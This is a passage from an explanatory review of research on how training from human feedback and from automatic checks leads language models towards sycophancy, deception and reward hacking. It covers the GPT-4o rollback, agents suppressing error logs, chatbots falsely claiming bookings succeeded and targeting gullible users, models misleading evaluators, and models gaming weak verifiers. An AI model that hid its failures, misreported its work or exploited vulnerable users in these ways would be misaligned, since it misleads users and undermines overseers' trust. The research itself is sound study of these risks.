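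Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy any further. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes *N* answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result for this method:

change in the share of agreeing answers = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where *U* is the fraction of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the one in question. In the worked case, if tiny differences break the ties within each group, the best of two answers agrees with the user 51% of the time and the best of eight 94% of the time. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so these figures would be the same if agreeing answers scored 0.51 instead of 1.0.

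### How often rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have this tilt. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, who either suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure or challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user, and 64 correcting answers by instructing it to put accuracy first. They then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

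On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user's mistake scored higher on average than truthful ones. The share was similar for three reward models of very different sizes, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer. Truthful answers therefore usually earned more reward, but on a large minority of prompts the model was rewarded more for confirming a mistake.

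The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so they may also have differed in tone. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging style would then appear to favor agreement. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Their reward models were also much smaller than those commercial developers often use.

A second test checked whether the tilt predicts behaviour. The researchers sorted the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-N to ordinary answers from a separate model, without telling it to agree or to correct. As *N* grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This partly follows from the setup, since the same reward model measured the tilt and picked the answers. But it shows that a tilt measured on staged answers carries over to answers that a model writes on its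 own. The separate model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If developers can't remove the bias from the ratings, they can try to cancel it in the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. For a single prompt, the right size is

λ = (1/s) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that is negative. In the worked case λ is 0.5, which brings the agreeing answers down to the same score as the correcting ones, and agreement stays at 30%. The penalty leaves the ranking within each group alone, so training can still favour clearer corrections over muddled ones. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the base policy, this one is the closest in KL divergence to what ordinary training would have produced. It does not make the model less sycophantic than it was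 at the start.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper also derives a single λ for all of them. It cites an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

The method needs a reliable agreement detector. It also needs to know which users are mistaken, or it would penalize the model for agreeing with people who are right. Both are hard because users often imply beliefs without stating them, and a model can endorse a belief just by choosing which facts to mention. A policy trained against an unreliable detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, which would be another instance of the appearance path. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, so it is unclear whether the correction preserves more of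 the benefits of RLHF than a cruder penalty would.

### When the KL penalty fails

Agreement bias comes from the raters, so even a perfect reward model would reproduce it. Reward models also make their own errors, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They could then score each policy both by the smaller model it was trained against and by the large one. As policies moved further from the base model, the large model's score rose and then fell, as Lambert describes. This is reward overoptimisation, which the KL penalty is meant to limit.

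Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty can fail to do this. They treat the reward as the sum of true utility and an error, and their result, like El-Mhamdi and Hoang's, depends on the tail of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Wealth is heavy-tailed and height is not, so a random sample of people may include someone a thousand times richer than average, but never someone a thousand times taller.

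Suppose that once in a million tries, the base policy produces an answer whose reward is 1,000 points too high. A new policy could copy the base policy 99% of the time and give one of these overrated answers the other 1%. Its average reward would rise by about 10 points, while its KL divergence from the base policy would be only about 0.08. If errors of a million points occur once in a trillion tries, the policy can gain the same 10 points by using them once in 100,000 answers, and the divergence falls below 0.0002. When the errors are heavy-tailed, a more extreme error can always produce the same gain with less divergence. The policy's reward can therefore grow without limit while its divergence shrinks towards zero, and its true utility is no better than the base policy's.

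This trick doesn't work when the error has a light tail. If the chance of an error of *t* points is e^(−t), a policy that gives answers with 1,000-point errors 1% of the time has a KL divergence of about 10, and choosing more extreme errors doesn't lower the divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty leads to ever higher utility.

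They tested two open reward models, using random text, text written by a language model, and a search for strings with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. The best string from the search was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 units of KL divergence and raise reward by less than 0.03 points. No search could cover every possible string, and the researchers warn that future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed, as financial returns are. Their proof shows only that such bad policies exist and score well, and what training finds depends on its dynamics.

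Light-tailed rating errors offer little protection against sycophancy. In the worked case, no answer scores above 1.0, so there are no extreme errors, yet agreement still rises steadily with optimisation strength. The reassuring theorem about light tails doesn't apply because it holds only when errors are independent of true utility, and a bias towards agreement specifically raises the scores of answers that confirm something false.

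### The GPT-4o rollback

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if raters favour answers that match their own beliefs, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply. They have not tested this, but chatbot companies collect a lot of feedback from users who rate replies to their own prompts with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

In April 2025 OpenAI added such data to the training of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday the company responded to the problem by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about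 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The theory shows how a modest change in weights could remove that check. Suppose the primary signal scores correcting answers 0.3 points higher on average, and user feedback scores agreeing answers 0.5 points higher. If user feedback makes up 30% of the total, the combined reward still favours correction. At 45%, it favours agreement, and training starts to push the model towards agreeing.

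OpenAI's reviews did not stop the release. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision. Such trials partly measure the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback used in training, so a model that had learned to please users would be expected to pass. The testers' doubts were more independent evidence, and OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such doubts even when user trials look good.

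OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post reports an experiment that removed only the new thumbs signal, so the episode fits the mechanism but doesn't show how much of the change that signal caused.

### Do people rate sycophantic answers higher?

The largest experiments on this question concern personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that supported or criticised that person. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

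Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back for similar advice. In the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the other one, and they were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These effects were larger in the imagined conflicts.

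However, the experiments had no neutral condition. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, give the chatbots' instructions for the live conversations. One chatbot treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other treated them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from participants' dislike of being condemned. The live conversations were also about participants' own conflicts, so nobody knew who had been at fault.

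*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared a chatbot without special instructions to versions told to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer on a test of factual questions, the objective version ended up correct 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. But when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four, the objective version got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. Its satisfaction rating averaged 3.8 on a five-point scale, against 4.4 for the ordinary chatbot.

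The two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one. Accuracy and ratings came from different tasks, so the study does not show that people preferred wrong answers. People may also have rated the objective chatbot lower because of its tone. In a second experiment, 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on their emails. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used.

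When people can compare chatbots directly, many choose the sycophantic one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. About 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Those who chose it tended to say it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than participants who chose another chatbot to say their choice had given the most useful advice.

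Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found less cause for concern. About 1,500 people worked on some of 30 economic tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI system before deciding or decided straight away. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 experts who had predicted the result, 82% expected the chatbot to drive these people further apart.

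A more sycophantic version, with 77% supporting considerations, had no clear effect on the distance between the two groups. Flattering advice can still contain useful facts, and in these tasks the facts seem to have outweighed the flattery until the flattery became too strong. This is consistent with the results on personal conflicts, because Conlon and Schwardmann compared advice from a chatbot with no advice, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with advice from a critical chatbot. People describing a quarrel also supply most of the facts, so the chatbot has fewer to add. In both sets of experiments, more sycophancy left people closer to their initial views.

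Users rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one, a small but statistically significant difference. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. All of them gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but with no upward trend since 2024. The researchers think developers may already have matched the level of sycophancy that users like best.

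Together with Naveed and Fain's results, this suggests that approval rises as a chatbot moves from challenging its users to supporting them, and then levels off. If so, training on user ratings should push a blunt model towards today's level of agreement and not much further. The GPT-4o update shows that developers can still overshoot, perhaps because a reward model that has learned from ordinary answers that more agreement is better will apply the same rule to extreme ones. The results are also averages over many users, so they can't show whether a model flatters only the people most likely to reward it.

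Developers also cannot count on users to notice sycophancy. In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues ran, participants used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the sycophantic chatbot as for the critical one.

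## Deceiving and influencing the people who give feedback

Users can read everything a sycophantic chatbot writes, but many raters see only part of what a system does. A programming agent may run hundreds of commands and hand over a short summary, and a travel assistant may fail to make a booking without the user seeing the attempt. In such cases, the system can earn approval by controlling what the rater finds out.

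### Ratings based on partial information

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns in this situation. In their model, the rater sees some evidence, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. When comparing two logs, the rater tends to choose the one that suggests better events. Standard RLHF treats these choices as judgements of the events themselves. With enough data, it therefore trains the policy to maximise apparent value, the average value a rater would infer from the evidence.

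Apparent value differs from true value whenever the rater guesses too high or too low:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF selects a policy over the one that is truly best, and the same events always produce the same evidence, then the selected policy must have at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better to the rater than the best policy does, and the rater overestimates it more. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the policy less than the best one, but its true value is lower. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending a whole meeting proving that they did last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

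The proof follows from the equation. The policy that RLHF prefers has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value. The gap between apparent and true value must therefore be larger for the preferred policy, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. The definition of "deceptive" concerns the effect on the rater's beliefs and doesn't require an intention to deceive.

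### An agent that hides its error messages

The paper's main example is an agent that installs software while the rater sees only the log. Installing the graphics drivers earns 1 point. The agent can then try to install CUDA, a set of programming tools that needs those drivers, which adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace. The rater dislikes concealment, so a hidden failure subtracts a further *r* points.

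A log that mentions only the drivers has two explanations. The agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1 point, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the failure, for a total of −4 − *r*. If the rater gives the second explanation a probability *h*, the silent log seems to be worth

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

An openly logged failure is worth −4. Hiding a failure therefore earns more approval than admitting it when 1 − *h*(5 + *r*) is greater than −4, or

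h < 5 / (5 + r)

When *r* is 1, the threshold is 83%. Even a rater who thinks a silent log probably hides a failure will prefer it to an admitted failure, because the innocent explanation is so much better. When *r* is 20, the threshold falls to 20%, because even a modest chance of something so bad outweighs the innocent explanation. Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated rater's choices, and the agents switched from hiding failures to logging them exactly where the formula predicts.

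The table shows two cases with *r* = 1. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and *h* is 50%. In the second, it succeeds one time in ten and *h* is 90%.

| Plan after installing the drivers | True value, case 1 | Apparent value, case 1 | True value, case 2 | Apparent value, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
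| Try CUDA and suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF leads to deceptive inflation: the agent suppresses errors, although logging them is better. In the second, the best plan is to stop, but a suspicious rater takes the short log as a sign of a hidden failure. RLHF therefore favors overjustification, in which the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail because the visible error message proves that it isn't hiding anything. A more trusting rater wouldn't help, since below the threshold the agent goes back to suppressing errors. If CUDA's chance of working is above zero but below one in three, RLHF doesn't lead to the best plan for any value of *h*.

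This model holds the rater's suspicion fixed. If an agent always tried to install CUDA and suppressed errors, every silent log would mean a failure, and a rater who knew this would stop rewarding silence. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true value match on average if the rater knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly. Real raters are unlikely to know that much about a policy that is still changing.

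Developers could correct for missing information if they knew what raters believe when they see each log. The researchers tried this in four cases where standard RLHF had failed, and the corrected method found the best policy in three, one of them by luck. The correction can fail when logs leave out too much. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log with or without error suppression, so the rater's choices can't show whether they value the two differently. The model also assumes that the evidence depends only on what happened, so it leaves out the additional ways an agent could mislead raters if it wrote its own progress reports.

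### Did RLHF make models better at fooling people?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real evaluators, using two tasks with known correct answers. In QuALITY, a model reads a long passage, chooses between two answers to a question and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

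For QuALITY, they trained one policy on a reward model that imitated human judgements of such arguments, and another on a general reward model trained on chatbot users' preferences. For APPS, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Their evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

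They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training. The readers had the passage and three minutes for each question. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which model had produced an output.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
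|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the models barely got better at either task. The false positive rate (last column) rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 on APPS. A few gullible evaluators can't explain the result, because most individual evaluators became less accurate. Laziness can't explain it either, because evaluators spent at least as much time on outputs from the trained models.

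Before training, the models' arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case a wrong program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's.

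In an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for being correct. The models gave more correct answers, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. On QuALITY, this reward did nothing to improve the arguments, and evaluators often said they were unsure. On APPS, evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether a program worked. These results suggest that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the misleading outputs.

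### A re-examination of the experiment

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the rewards were flawed in ways that ordinary RLHF would avoid. They had planned to build on the experiment and reproduced its simulated part for QuALITY with the general reward model. Their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that the original researchers had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

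The reason was in the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), although the passages averaged about 5,000. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to settle the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument but none of the story, so they could judge how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it.

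The critics then reran this one setting with several changes. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, rewrote the reward model's instructions, and had the policy reason before it answered. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up.

To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues restored the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story was responsible for most of the improvement. But reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, as it had originally. They attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text, and this test doesn't support that, because the new model or the new instructions were enough to remove the pattern. Their definition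 of reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall, so it excludes a model that grows more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, which is roughly what the original study reported.

The critics did not repeat the human study, so they don't know how evaluators would have judged the corrected model's mistakes. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, even though it also lacked the story. For APPS, they found that the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not rerun that training, but wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on APPS.

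Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argued that real raters have no time to check every answer against a long article, and that a reward model that isn't given the story simulates this. They also said that truncation is common in training software, and that they had neither instructed the models to deceive nor rewarded deception directly.

The reply has some merit, since overseers do often approve work they haven't checked. But the readers in the study had the passage in front of them, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. The QuALITY result is therefore best read as a test of the situation Lang and colleagues describe, in which the source of the reward lacks access to the relevant facts. It is weak evidence about RLHF with informed overseers. The APPS result has held up better so far,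 mainly because nobody has rerun it. Experiments from both sides suggest that models learn to give correct answers when the source of the reward can detect them.

### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Unlike most paid raters, users tell a model about their lives, and it can adapt its replies to each of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training rewards a model for pleasing such users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, let it talk to more simulated users and repeated the process.

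The researchers chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble. In therapy conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, because those users rated encouragement highly. In conversations about politics, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks and nudge them towards it.

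The fourth setting resembles the example of the hidden error messages. A user asks the chatbot to book something, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or suggested that the user might not want to travel after all.

The researchers then made only a minority of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when gameable users made up 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The gameable users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the chatbot also learned to target them when the descriptions differed in other ways. Standard tests for sycophancy and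 toxicity showed no change in this model, presumably because they contained few prompts like those from gameable users.

Two safeguards worked poorly. The first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. In the therapy conversations, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the model safer than it was.

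The second safeguard used another AI model to remove conversations with harmful replies before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter had trouble detecting this as harmful, so the chatbot could still earn approval this way.

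### How realistic are the simulated users?

No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting. The nudging conversations are the least realistic. The simulated user goes through with the harmful act, enjoys it and then rates the chatbot more highly. Since the researchers built this reaction into the simulation, the experiment can't show how often real people would respond that way.

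The 2% result makes realism less important, because the argument requires only that a few users reward harmful replies. But a real chatbot would have to identify those users from much weaker hints, and their ratings would have to outweigh everything else that goes into training.

Real conversations suggest that such ratings exist. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, make their moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

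The data can't show that the risky replies caused the higher ratings. As Sharma and colleagues point out, people may simply like to defer to someone else. Users also rate a reply before they have experienced the results. Some users who sent personal messages drafted by Claude later regretted it and said the words weren't their own.

Meta has trained a model on this kind of feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, fitted a reward model to the heart reactions users left on the Meta AI chatbot's replies. They added its score to rewards for helpfulness and safety and tested the resulting models on live users. A small weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%. Three times that weight raised it by 28% but lowered the model's helpfulness score further. Safety scores fell at both weights.

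When training optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, often at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the reward model had apparently learned to associate warm farewells with hearts. Meta had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. That link may not hold for hearts given in response to affectionate goodbyes.

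### Changing what the overseer wants

The lie about a booking works through the appearance path because it would mislead anyone who read the message. Showing users the failed booking would expose the lie, but it wouldn't undo influence that had changed what users want.

The therapy conversations fit neither deception nor influence well. The user sees the whole reply and rates it highly because it supports something they already wanted. The chatbot exploits this preference but has little chance to change it, because each conversation contains only one reply. The nudging conversations are closer to influence, since the chatbot changes what the user does and so how they feel when they give later ratings.

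A system might gain approval by changing the preferences of the person who rates it. Suppose a person rates thoughtful articles 6 and angry posts 4. A month of angry posts changes their taste, and in the second month they rate such posts 9. Over two months, articles earn 6 + 6 = 12 points and angry posts earn 4 + 9 = 13, so a system that maximises total approval will show the angry posts. Those posts deserve only 8 points by the person's original taste but 18 by their new taste, so the choice of plan depends on which taste is used to judge it.

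*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) traces the theory of this incentive from 2022 research on recommender systems to 2024 work on reinforcement learning in general. The later work introduced the Dynamic Reward MDP, a model in which the reward function can change as the system influences people. Developers who use it must specify whose preferences, and from what time, the system should serve.

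Evidence that ratings can shift is easier to find than evidence that training exploits this. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tried to change how raters compare options so that their choices would fit the learning algorithm's assumptions. In every experiment, training the raters led the algorithm to learn a reward closer to the intended one. Rewording the question also helped, though the effect depended on the task. These changes were deliberate and useful, and they may have altered only how people expressed their preferences. They still show that a rating depends partly on what the rater has been told beforehand, which can include much of what a chatbot says to its users.

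The sycophantic chatbot that Cheng and colleagues tested changed how users judged their own quarrels, but the researchers had instructed it to behave that way, so it hadn't learned to do so through training. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding a model over conversations of up to ten steps, where gradual influence would have more time to increase the reward. Training was unstable, and harmful behaviour was no more common than with one or two steps. None of these studies trained a model on repeated feedback from the same real people and measured whether their preferences changed.

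One proposed safeguard is to limit how much a system may change people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those they would have under a baseline policy. It sets one limit on the total difference over time and another on the shift in any single step. If someone would choose a risky investment 20% of the time under the baseline and 35% after using the system, the shift is 15 percentage points. The limits leave room for some change because good advice changes minds too, but someone has to choose the baseline, and the right one may vary with a person's age and culture. Ward and colleagues warn that using such a limit as a training penalty could also give a system an incentive to hold people to the baseline.

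### Accidental and deliberate deception

These experiments support different claims, depending on who introduced the flaw. Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF can favour deception when raters lack information, and their simulations confirm the calculation. Williams and colleagues show that a trained chatbot will find and exploit users who reward harmful behaviour, but the researchers built those users. Both results show that training can produce deception without anyone asking for it, but not how often this happens in practice.

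The clearest cases from ordinary development are Meta's affectionate farewells and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. In both, a company trained a model on real users' feedback and got behaviour it did not want. These cases involved flattery and gaming a rating, but nobody showed that either model had learned to hide facts from the people who rated it. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led to such problems in real products, but they doubt that the study by Wen and colleagues reveals much about the same risk with paid raters. That study comes closest to showing accidental deception of real evaluators. Its strongest surviving evidence is from the programming task, where the researchers designed the weak reward themselves.

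*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared released Llama models from before and after their developer trained them to follow instructions, which included RLHF. In a conversation about nutrition, where honesty served the task, the trained models were up to 70% less deceptive. In a conversation about housing, where deception helped the speaker, measured deception rose by 32% for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 235% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Nobody had set out to train deceptive models, and the pattern could have arisen even if no rater ever rewarded a lie, because the trained models are also better at pursuing whatever goal a prompt gives them.

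Models can mislead people without lying in the usual sense. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that reward hacking makes language models indifferent to the truth, which leads to unverified claims, empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with true statements). A rater who checks individual facts would miss paltering.

Accidental deception may also be harder to detect than the kind researchers create on purpose. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the models from Wen's team's own experiment. A definite trigger switched on the first model's bad behaviour, while a model that has only learned to argue persuasively may have no internal signal that separates its false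 answers from its true ones.

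## Training on outcomes instead of opinions

Sycophancy and deception work by changing what an overseer believes or likes, so neither can raise a reward that a program computes by checking the result. Researchers call training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it has become the main way to train language models to reason. In a small-scale experiment by Wen and colleagues, answers from a model rewarded for correctness misled evaluators much less than answers from a model rewarded for being convincing.

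### The case for checking results

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually pure example of training on outcomes. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had learned to predict text and trained it on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places. A fixed rule compared mathematical answers with the known solutions, test cases checked the programs, and nobody rated the reasoning.

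For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward with those of the whole group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Leaving aside the reward for format, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more common. A confident wrong answer gets the same advantage as a hesitant one because tone doesn't affect the score. If all 16 answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from them, so the method needs problems that the model can sometimes solve.

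On a 2024 American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average for human competitors. DeepSeek had skipped the usual stage of training on worked solutions because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. The model began to write longer answers, check its own work and try alternative approaches, although nobody had taught it to. These habits are common in human writing, so the model probably didn't invent them, but an overseer who preferred short, tidy solutions might have trained them away.

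The check is stricter in formal mathematics. Lean is a computer language for writing proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system that learned to find Lean proofs by training on millions of problems. For a very hard problem, it generated millions of variants and learned from those as well. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. No team of raters could have graded that many attempts. Lean can also confirm a proof that no overseer would have thought of, so the raters' ability is no longer a limit.

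DeepSeek used fixed rules instead of learned reward models in its reasoning training, partly because it had seen policies exploit such models in large training runs. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that policies also learned to exploit a language model fine-tuned to verify mathematical answers, while training against a rule-based check showed no such instability.

### A recorded outcome is a measurement

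An automatic check replaces the overseer in the causal graph, but it still stands between the outcome and the reward, so the appearance path remains. If the robotic hand's reward depended on a weight sensor under the object, for example, the hand could earn it by knocking the object off the table.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found such a gap in widely used models. Each task described imaginary trains, some going east and some west, and asked for a rule that explained the difference, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The usual check applies the rule to the same trains and compares the directions. A list of the eastbound trains' names also passes, although it explains nothing. The researchers therefore renamed every train and checked the same answer again, which makes a list of the old names fail but doesn't affect a real rule.

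Models with RLVR training, including the GPT-5 family, sometimes gave lists, while models without it, including GPT-4.5, gave none. Of the 498 lists, 458 came from the harder half of the tasks, and when the researchers let GPT-5 mini reason for longer, its count rose from 0 to 84. The models with and without RLVR training differ in many other ways, so the better evidence comes from an experiment with two identical base models. The one trained against the usual check scored increasingly better on that check than on the renamed version. The one trained against the renamed version showed almost no gap. Both results come from a single family of logic puzzles, but they show that the weak check caused the behaviour and that a stricter one removed it.

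Developers may not notice the problem during training, because the reward goes up either way. Let *p* be the share of answers that the check accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the check never rejects a correct answer, then

share of correct answers = p × (1 − q)

Suppose training raises *p* from 60% to 80% and *q* from 50% to 70%. The reward rises by a third, but the share of correct answers falls from 30% to 24%.

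Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record cannot show whether the check accepted wrong answers. The record contains the prompts, the answers, the check's verdicts and anything computed from them, and it would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. More verdicts from the same check don't help. Finding the errors requires information about correctness that the check did not provide, such as the judgment of someone who reads the answers and spots the mistakes.

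Their main experiment used a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which those two were right and the earlier ones were wrong. After ordinary training, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and adjusted the training to make the errors they found less likely. The share of correct answers reached 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer.

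The experiment made cheating easy, since 30% of the examples the model had previously learned from contained the error. In simpler simulations, correctness rose along with the reward when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, but fell throughout when half were wrong.

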